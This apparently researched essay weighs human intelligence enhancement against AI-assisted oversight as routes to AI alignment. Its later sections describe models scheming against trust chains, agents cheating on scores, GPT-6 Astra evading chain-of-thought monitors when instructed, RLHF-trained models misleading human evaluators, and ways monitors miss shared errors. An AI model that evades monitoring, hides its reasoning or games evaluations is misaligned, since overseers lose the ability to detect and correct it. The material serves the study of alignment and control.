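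The current version of the idea comes largely from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers must stop before they build a superintelligent system. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade researching alignment, much of it at MIRI, and now promotes research into intelligence amplification. The idea has begun to attract funding. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen invited scientists to apply to a themed round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He would be one of several recommenders and would not have the final say.

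### The case

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can probably solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were reliably fooled even though knowing how to turn lead into gold, as a nuclear physicist does, ought to feel different from only believing that one knows. Such mistakes are tolerable in most sciences because failed experiments eventually correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure with a superintelligent system to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

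To see why judgement matters so much here, suppose there are 100 plans for aligning such a system and one of them works. A researcher who accepts 90% of working plans and 10% of failing ones will accept, on average, 0.9 working plans and 9.9 failing ones, so a plan she accepts has only about an 8% chance of working. If she became better only at rejecting failing plans, and accepted just one in a thousand of them, the chance would be 90%.

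Yudkowsky and Soares hope for this kind of judgement from people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, and they would still make mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident. Einstein's work is also evidence that careful thought can sometimes replace trial and error. He worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious.

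They see less hope in asking AI systems to solve alignment. They argue that an AI system able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposal. But people come "pre-aligned", since the smartest of them have the same basic social motives as everyone else. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the site, adds that people can tell, to some extent, who is kind and who is ruthless. It also suggests that smarter people might design better treaties, and that if they sped up science and medicine, there would be less reason to rush into superhuman AI.

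The comparison with alchemy is a problem for the argument, because Isaac Newton was an alchemist. Einstein spent his last decades on a unified field theory that never worked. Despite their great intelligence, neither man could reliably tell which kind of knowledge he had. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that this is why researchers need to go further than Newton and Einstein, but then they are counting on an ability that no known person has had.

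### Reviewers and researchers

An enhanced person could work as a reviewer who keeps up with what AI systems produce, or as a researcher who finds a way to build systems that need far less reviewing. The current case for enhancement depends on the researcher, though people who hear about "smarter overseers" often think of the reviewer.

Enhancement would do little for the reviewer. In the earlier example, a company's agents doubled their activity every year, and after five years its ten reviewers could check 5% of the agents' actions. If enhancement doubled the reviewers' capacity, they could check 10%, the same share they could have checked a little over a year earlier without it. Someone who read twice as fast would still need 17 years to read the transcripts from the July attack. Greater intelligence would not necessarily keep a reviewer alert through a long shift either. It would help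 most with comprehension, for example when she has to judge an argument that none of her colleagues can follow.

A research result keeps its value as AI output grows, just as the design of a reliable safety valve protects steam boilers that nobody has built yet. An inspector, by contrast, has more work with every new boiler. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers would only need to be intelligent enough to design an aligned system, not vastly superintelligent.

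How high that level is remains a guess. Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), thinks it will take solutions to philosophical problems that are beyond the present population in the time available. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. On the usual IQ scale this would be:

100 + 7 × 15 = 205

About one person in a trillion would have an IQ seven standard deviations above the mean, if IQ followed the bell curve that far out. In a population of eight billion, we would expect about eight people at six standard deviations and none at seven.

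Even if enhanced researchers found a plan that works, officials would still have to decide whether to act on it. If ordinary researchers can't recognise such a plan, neither can the officials. They would have to rely on the enhanced researchers' explanations, their record on other problems, and whether those who worked independently agreed. This may well be easier than judging an AI system's plan, but it is the same kind of problem.

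### Why it needs a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares say their proposal cannot work during an AI race. They don't expect enhanced researchers to beat the rest of the industry to an aligned system. The plan would need many such researchers working for years or decades, so the first step is to shut down the companies developing the most advanced AI. They offer to work towards the shutdown even with people who think human enhancement should be illegal.

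Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is the top priority, but thinks people should work on enhancement even if they can't count on getting one. In *New cause area* (2026), he argues that nobody should be more than 80% sure that artificial general intelligence will arrive within 15 years. He also argues that a pause has to end some day, and that if alignment is still unsolved, "you still need an out". He favours genetic methods, so the enhanced children would have to grow up before they could work as researchers. He estimates this would take 15 to 20 years, while Riccardo Zucco, in a comment on the post, estimates 20 to 25.

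Benson-Tilsen also estimates that having such researchers in 40 years rather than 50 would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, by something like a percentage point. A simple model shows how this could be. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that someone builds a disastrous AI system:

| Chance of disaster each year | No disaster in 40 years | No disaster in 50 years | Difference |
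|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6 points |
| 2% | 45% | 36% | 8 points |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |

If the chance of a disaster is 5% a year, one becomes more likely than not within 14 years. If the enhanced researchers then had a one in five chance of solving the problem, getting them ten years sooner would raise the overall chance of success by about one percentage point, close to Benson-Tilsen's figure. But lowering the yearly chance of disaster to 2% would raise the chance of reaching year 40 without one from 13% to 45%, so the halt matters much more than the ten years saved.

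A halt of that length would also give ordinary researchers several more decades, so the case for enhancement holds only if they would still fail. Benson-Tilsen believes they would. He says the problem is nowhere near being solved in time and that extra resources basically don't help at the moment. He has long experience, but Christiano, Irving and others who work on amplification and debate are evidently more hopeful about what people can do with help.

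### The reversal test

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, whose title abbreviates "human intelligence amplification" and "existential risk", Benson-Tilsen gives a short argument that smarter people would make AI less dangerous:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk.
2. It is implausible that the current level of intelligence happens to be the best one for keeping the risk low.
3. Therefore, making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

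He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof. He took the method from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which tries to identify when people oppose a change merely because it is a change. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad overall and that lowering it would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than those on either side. Few levels are, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

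In Bostrom and Ord's second version, an accident puts a chemical in the water supply that gives everyone mild brain damage. Scientists invent a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage, and people take it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become smarter than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would add more of the chemical to prevent this. It is then hard to see why they should refuse the therapy if there had been no accident, since the result would be the same.

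This is a good argument against an unexplained preference for the intelligence people happen to have. It gives weaker support to Benson-Tilsen's conclusion, because his first premise is doubtful. If people had been slightly less intelligent, they might have taken another century to invent computers, or never have learned to train large neural networks. Bostrom and Ord consider the consequences as a whole, and lower intelligence would plainly be bad for medicine and much else, whereas Benson-Tilsen considers only the risk from AI. Someone can consistently believe that less intelligent people would face less danger from AI but have worse lives in other respects. She doesn't claim that the present level of intelligence is best, so under the test she has nothing to explain.

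The size of the change matters too. A walker on a hillside in thick fog is probably not at the top, so a small step in one direction or the other will take her higher, but a leap of a mile might take her over the top and down the other side. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, and an increase of seven standard deviations is very large.

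Bostrom and Ord consider several replies to the reversal test, including the difficulty of adjusting to smarter people. They answer that schools and tax codes need adjusting only once, while the benefits last. This answer is less reassuring if the greatest danger from AI comes during the adjustment. Benson-Tilsen raises a version of this problem in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects reasons why amplification might increase the risk, including some he thinks are false. The version he gives is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could weaken whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought.

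### Would they still want the same things?

The plan assumes that enhanced people will keep roughly human motives. That assumption could fail because of value drift, a change in what someone cares about as their abilities or circumstances change. An enhanced adult might come to find other people's concerns trivial. A child with unusual genes has no earlier values to drift from, but could still grow up to care about different things than the people who hoped the child would become a safety researcher.

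Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, whereas AI systems are enormously different from people. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Such change also isn't always a loss. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as their minds develop, and nobody thinks it bad for them to grow up.

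Benson-Tilsen considers the danger much greater for whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, than for methods that modify a working brain. The deeper brain structures, which have a lot to do with what people value, are more varied than the cortex and would be harder to model accurately. An emulation might therefore reason well but care about the wrong things.

Some of the reasons in *Part 2* are about society rather than the brain. Society has little experience with enhanced people, so it might be worse at teaching them its values and at noticing when they were mistaken or lying. Parents who used the technology early might be unusually reckless or eager to enlist their children in a cause, and enhanced people who faced persecution might turn against everyone else. Zucco suggests subsidising enhancement only for people who also agree to have their character improved,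 though he admits it is hard to say who should decide what counts as an improvement.

The best evidence for the optimists is that very intelligent people today mostly have ordinary human motives, but this evidence covers only today's range of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's reassuring comparison is about "modestly smarter" people, while Benson-Tilsen is aiming for a level of ability at which nobody has ever observed anyone's motives. He stops at seven standard deviations because he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk.

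### If people can keep their values, why can't AI?

This reassurance can also be used to argue against the plan. If a mind can become much more intelligent without losing its values, developers could perhaps improve a well-behaved AI system in the same way, with no need for enhanced people. And if nobody should trust a powerful mind that they can't analyse piece by piece, then nobody should trust a person with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status.

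One answer is that good behaviour and good motives are different. Most people already care about others to some extent, and enhancement only has to preserve this. Training rewards an AI system for its output, and a system can produce kind words for reasons unrelated to kindness. Making such a system more intelligent would make it better at pursuing whatever goals it already had. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked.

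That answer works only as long as nobody can find or build an AI system with good motives and confirm that it has them. If researchers could do this, AI would be easier to improve safely than people. Developers can copy an AI system, run thousands of tests on it, record its internal activity and undo a change that goes wrong. They can't do most of this with a person, and it would be monstrous to try. The dispute therefore depends on how well people can establish an AI system's motives. Interpretability offers promising but incomplete tools for doing so.

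### Where the extra talent would go

One objection, which Benson-Tilsen takes seriously, is that enhanced people might choose to build AI, as many of the most capable people already do. *Part 2* distinguishes research that scales up existing methods, which requires money and large data centres, from research that looks for new ideas. Added intelligence would help the second kind more directly, and the second kind is also harder to regulate because someone can do it on an ordinary computer.

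Alignment also needs new ideas, but it may use extra talent less efficiently than AI development does. AI developers can run many experiments at once, see what works, and often combine the improvements. *Part 2* suggests that each alignment researcher first has to understand why earlier approaches failed, which makes the work harder to divide among many people. Alignment would gain most from a few extraordinary people, while AI development would also gain from many moderately smart ones.

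Enhancement might not be enough even if it sped up alignment research as much as AI development. Suppose that at the present speed it would take 30 years to build a dangerous system and 45 to learn how to align one. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would take 15 and 22.5 years. The dangerous system would still come first, and it would arrive 15 years sooner than without enhancement. If AI development were halted, doubling the speed of alignment research would clearly help.

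*Part 1* gives several reasons why the extra talent might still help overall. Good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, as it takes more knowledge to heal someone with a knife than to hurt them. If millions of brilliant people were curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. Smarter leaders of AI companies might also understand the danger better, and people would find it harder to dismiss warnings from those who were obviously more capable than themselves. Benson-Tilsen adds that if society steers its smartest people into dangerous work, that is a hard problem that may itself take more intelligence to solve.

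There is some evidence against the argument about leaders. The heads of several AI companies already say that their technology could be catastrophic, but they continue to build it. This may be less because they lack intelligence than because they have no reason to stop while their competitors continue. One reader of *Part 2* argued that intelligence seems to do little for a person's sense of what is important, since millions of people have an IQ above 145 but almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that influencing other traits would also be valuable, for instance through good parenting. A plan that needs wiser people as well as smarter ones is harder to carry out, because there is no accepted test of wisdom comparable to an IQ test.

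### Access and power

Enhancement could also give some people lasting power over others. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against germline modification (genetic changes that pass to later generations), warns in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* of new forms of inequality and discrimination, and of a new era of eugenics. It says more than 40 countries formally prohibit the practice. In *Human Gene Editing Frequently Asked Questions*, it doubts that enhancement would spread from the rich to everyone else, because children of wealthy parents would also have better schools and other advantages. Even if the modified genes had no effect, they could mark the people who carry them as a privileged class.

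One commenter on *New cause area* predicted that if Bulgarians adopted genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, the Bulgarians would treat the Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary a lot and come from many backgrounds, with no clear line between them and other children. He wants the technology to be cheap, legal and widely available, and to appear first in a liberal democracy. He also rejects eugenics, by which he means policies such as paying certain kinds of people to have children. But as the commenter pointed out, inventors have little say in how others use their technology.

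Wide access to enhancement would make it harder for a small group to gain control, but it would also remove any chance to choose people for their character and send more talent into AI development. Benson-Tilsen therefore assumes open access in *Part 2*, as the stricter test of his view. Yudkowsky and Soares say more about a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses working under supervision. They accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab, but think good institutions could probably prevent one.

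Such a team would be hard to supervise. Nobody else could do its members' work, so outsiders would struggle to tell an honest mistake from a deception, much as people now struggle with AI systems. Still, the team's size would be limited because its members couldn't copy themselves. They would also need sleep, salaries and laboratories, and they might report one another.

### Children made for a purpose

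Benson-Tilsen expects genetic changes before birth to be the method that works, and acknowledges that a baby can't consent to them. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Where do we draw the lines on human gene editing* (2022), a writer who makes a living from gene editing calls editing human embryos an "ethical abyss" for this reason, and thinks changes to the human gene pool require broad public agreement about the risks. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that only 30% of people support using the technology to raise intelligence.

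No child consents to the genes it gets naturally, or to its schooling. Benson-Tilsen adds that parents could also choose genes that made the child unusually healthy and sane. This is a reasonable answer when the parents are acting for the child's sake, but it is weaker when the purpose is to produce somebody who can solve alignment, because the child bears the risk of an unfamiliar procedure partly for the benefit of others. The reversal test doesn't settle the matter either, since Bostrom and Ord deliberately leave open whether some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences.

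Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan raises ethical problems, but say that if no other solution looks as promising, people have to weigh those problems against everyone dying. Benson-Tilsen is more cautious about justifying a controversial technology by existential risk alone, and argues that it would also benefit the children and society. He describes it as something parents would use on behalf of their own children.

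If enhanced children are free to choose their careers, nobody can rely on them to become alignment researchers. If one in twenty chose this work, a programme would have to enhance a thousand children to get fifty researchers. If people believed that humanity's survival depended on those fifty, the other 950 might not feel free to choose other work. Methods that work on adults would avoid this problem, because adults can volunteer.

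### A fixed gain against a moving target

An enhancement raises a person's ability by a fixed amount, whereas developers replace their AI systems with better ones every few months. Systems that keep improving will eventually overtake the enhanced person. This objection is close to decisive for a reviewer but weaker for an alignment researcher, because the ability she needs depends on how hard alignment is, not on how capable AI systems have become. She only has to reach that level before someone builds a dangerous system, which is again why the plan needs a halt.

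The method she finds still has to work on later systems. If it were reliable only up to some level of capability, somebody would have to extend it before developers built more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want an AI system whose alignment is stable, and such a system could presumably help align its successors. In that case, enhanced people would produce the first trustworthy AI system, and AI would do much of the later work. Enhanced people could also develop the next round of enhancement, but with genetic methods each generation would take about twenty years to grow up.

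## The view that AI systems should do most of the overseeing

Companies that develop AI can't put off oversight until people have been enhanced. They usually deal with the shortage of human attention by having AI systems read, test and criticise the work of other AI systems. People set the rules, audit samples and decide the cases that an AI overseer flags. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes this kind of change as a move from giving commands to allocating attention.

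The company in the earlier example shows the appeal of this view. After five years its agents take 32,000 actions a day, and its reviewers can check 1,610. If 32 of the day's actions are harmful and the reviewers choose at random, they find one or two. If an AI monitor reads everything and flags 640 actions, including nine-tenths of the harmful ones, the reviewers can check every flagged action, find about 29 harmful ones, and still have time for 970 random checks. The random checks test the monitor slowly, since the reviewers would find a harmful action it had missed only about once every ten days.

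Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* illustrates the idea with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help her, some flatter her, and some want her money. She can't judge their business plans, but if the candidates criticise one another, as in a debate, she may only need to verify basic facts. This works much less well if the dishonest candidates cover for each other.

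### What a monitoring model reads

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer or act. A monitoring model is usually another language model that has been told what behaviour to look for. It reads the agent's chain of thought, its commands and their results, and gives a verdict or a score. Software or a person then decides whether to let the work continue.

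An agent's written reasoning can reveal why it took an action when the action alone does not. If an agent deletes a failing test, the test may have been out of date, or the agent may have wanted to hide a fault. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but the reasoning before it may show which explanation is correct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

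When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it added monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, which takes significant computing power. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company relies mainly on training to prevent misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

### A chain of trust

As AI systems become more capable, their monitors have to improve too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out that frontier models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they could also help align those successors. If so, people could judge one model themselves and use it to help oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then help oversee the next.

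*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes such a plan in detail. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 and human researchers then work out how to align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. Each link depends on several conditions:

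- The agent doing the research must not be sabotaging it.
- The next agent must be only slightly more capable, so that the research it needs is within the current agent's reach.
- The estimate must be calibrated. Among models that receive a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 should be safe.
- People and agents must be able to assess the research the next agent will produce, or the chain ends there.

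If each of ten links has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 90%. At 95% per link, it falls to about 60%. These figures assume that one failure doesn't make others more likely, but here it would. If Agent 4 were scheming, for example, it would be helping to produce the evidence about Agent 5.

Failures are much less dangerous when someone notices them. If people and Agent 4 can't find a way to align Agent 5, they know they have failed and can stop. If an error goes unnoticed, they won't know to stop, even if the agents are honest.

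### When the checkers share mistakes

Extra monitors, like the extra answers in the tree of 781 questions, help much less when they make the same mistakes. If 5% of harmful actions fool all three monitors for the same reason, at least 5% get through, and a fourth monitor with the same weakness won't catch those actions.

Shared errors also make safety research look stronger than it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the chance falls only to about 11%.

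Shared training is one reason to expect such overlap, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives others. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. According to the paper, AI systems will probably also make some mistakes that no human researcher would be likely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Papers that appear independent when compared in pairs may still depend on each other as a larger group.

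A monitor from a different company would probably share fewer errors with the system it watches, although both companies may have trained on much of the same text. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add more checks. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents could do one part of alignment research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten known failures, looking for ways to train it out of a small model. They read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitor had approved the code, they trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents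 kept trying for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities didn't count.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% would close 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

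| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by best method | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 7 |
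| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its answer | 60% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | none |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | none |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | none |
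| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents would cost roughly $130 for that time at about $4 per agent-hour, not counting the computers used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

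Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* does not treat its comparison of agents and people as direct, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and picking the highest can inflate a result. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by luck with a standard deviation of five points, the highest would be about 13 points above the average, while the highest of six would be about six points above it. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents over several runs, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

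Anthropic sees the results as support for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. In the experiment, people also chose the failures, the tests and the rules. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, but this doesn't mean that human research was unnecessary, because the agents relied heavily on published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one known technique.

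In the part of the study closest to a chain of trust, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is encouraging for one link in such a chain, but the early version had already had some alignment training. The score also came from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, so it may overstate the gain.

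People already knew how to measure all ten failures, and the revised paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. A rare or new failure may have no test that agents can use to improve their fixes. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would take much longer than half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up research that has a reliable score, but it provides little evidence about alignment research that has no clear test of success.

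The researchers also used an AI monitor to check for cheating. It read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

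### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

OpenAI reported a similar change the following month. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it wrote there. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. The model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

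OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The drop could mean that Astra behaves better or that the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next one's, the flags would halve even if behaviour hadn't improved. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, so weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But confirming an improvement with a monitor is harder when the model's reasoning is less informative.

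Part of the dispute concerns Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method that leaves some of the model's reasoning steps out of its written chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had limited its use of the method and that the first report had caused undue alarm. But he and several colleagues had warned about the problem in a 2025 paper they helped write, which called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

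The decline shows that a stronger model can be harder to monitor than its predecessor, even when its developer is trying to keep it monitorable. It doesn't show that Astra is deceiving its users, because OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Interpretability could provide some of them, since it can detect concepts that a model has not written down.

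### Who oversees the overseer?

One objection is that the plan requires a trustworthy AI system before people can establish that any AI system is trustworthy. If people can't tell whether an agent is aligned, a monitor of the same kind is another system they can't verify.

Developers may be able to start with a system that is too limited to do serious harm, whatever its motives. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers spent a total of about four person-months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clarity but dispute the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012, for example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent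 out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million without any stealth. The reviewers also point out that developers are working to give models some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on.

A limited model is still a reasonable first overseer because its job can be narrow. A monitor that only reads transcripts doesn't need permission to change software or move money, and people can measure how well it monitors without first settling whether it has good motives. But a model that is safe because it is limited may miss what a stronger model is doing, so using a limited model makes more sense for the first overseer in a chain than for later ones.

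### Proposals people cannot check

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan because they think nobody could check an AI system's proposal for aligning superintelligence. Asking a second AI system would only help if people had good reason to trust it on the same question.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith replies that much of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. They can repeat an experiment or check its predictions even if an AI system designed it. He accepts that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. A commenter on the LessWrong version adds that capability research has objective measures, such as revenue, and can recover from failures, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong.

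The history of science supports both sides. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that physicists believed for decades in a luminiferous aether that carried light, but corrected the mistake through experiment and new theory. Alignment researchers can correct mistakes this way only while a failed experiment is harmless. Carlsmith's reply is therefore much stronger for research on today's models than for a final proposal that people can test only by relying on it.

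### Tools that need oversight themselves

AI systems that build oversight tools also give people more to oversee. One person would need 13 working weeks to read the 1,601 short papers in the study by Chen and colleagues, at 20 minutes each. The monitors that checked the papers and the code were AI systems too. If agents eventually choose the measures of alignment as well, one flawed measure could mislead all the research that uses it.

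The outside review of DeepMind's argument describes how this could cause harm over time. A model could deliberately weaken a company's safety systems, or staff could rely on the model so much that they let those systems decay. A later model could then exploit the weakness.

Ordinary software can enforce some rules, so people don't need an endless series of AI monitors to deal with this. In the automated research study, the operating system kept the hidden tests away from the agents, and each paper was locked before its author saw the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also suggests having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those results, which would show how much they had preserved. People would have far less to read, though the original research could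 still be wrong.

### Planted failures

Researchers can test an AI overseer without trusting it by giving it problems whose answers people already know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with help from AI. The first team knows where every error is, so it can count the ones the second team misses. Researchers could also use finished projects whose results are too recent for the model to have learned, or questions that experts can judge but the people in the test cannot.

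Such tests can give useful numbers. If an overseer catches all of 100 planted failures, its true miss rate for failures of that kind is probably below 3%. Tests on models with planted flaws have also had some success. A comment on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* says that probes were very good at detecting deception in "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave under certain conditions.

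The 3% figure applies only if real failures resemble the planted ones, and people can't plant kinds of failure they haven't thought of. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Planted failures are therefore better evidence about a monitor's ordinary mistakes than about deliberate deception by a system more capable than the people who designed the test.

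## Evidence on how well people check AI work, alone and with help

Much of the disagreement so far is about whether checking AI work stays easier than doing it as systems improve, and whether help can keep ordinary people useful as checkers. For some tasks, checking is easier. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a minute that each row, column and box of the solution contains nine different digits. A program or a summary of a long report has no such simple test, and a reader may accept it because it looks right. Researchers have tested people on tasks like these. They have also used weaker language models in place of people, which is cheaper but doesn't always give the same results.

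### Training for approval

Developers often train a language model on human approval. People rate its answers, another model learns to predict their ratings, and training rewards answers with a high predicted rating. If people tend to approve certain kinds of wrong answer, training may produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a model's work from before and after such training, without telling them which was which.

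Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged answers to questions about a long passage. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for one of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged short programs, and could write and run their own tests. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often and made more mistakes in judging it:

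| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements before | Mistaken judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, ratings of answers to this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Choosing between two answers at random gives an error rate of 50%, so the 58.5% is worse than guessing.

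In a pilot study, people checking a program typically wrote only two or three tests of their own, with easy inputs. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

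The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (3,750 words), which would take 16 minutes to read at average speed. Those judging programs had ten minutes, whereas the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem, reliably exposed the faulty programs. The study is therefore good evidence that training for approval can make work harder to check quickly, but weaker evidence about checkers with enough time and thorough tests. The models were also small even for 2024, with seven billion parameters each.

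The kind of probe that had detected sleeper agents so well did no better than chance at detecting these unplanned errors, so a method can pass a test on planted flaws and still miss the ones that ordinary training produces.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for the number of merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The developers used two AI coding tools, first Cursor and then Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released during this period.

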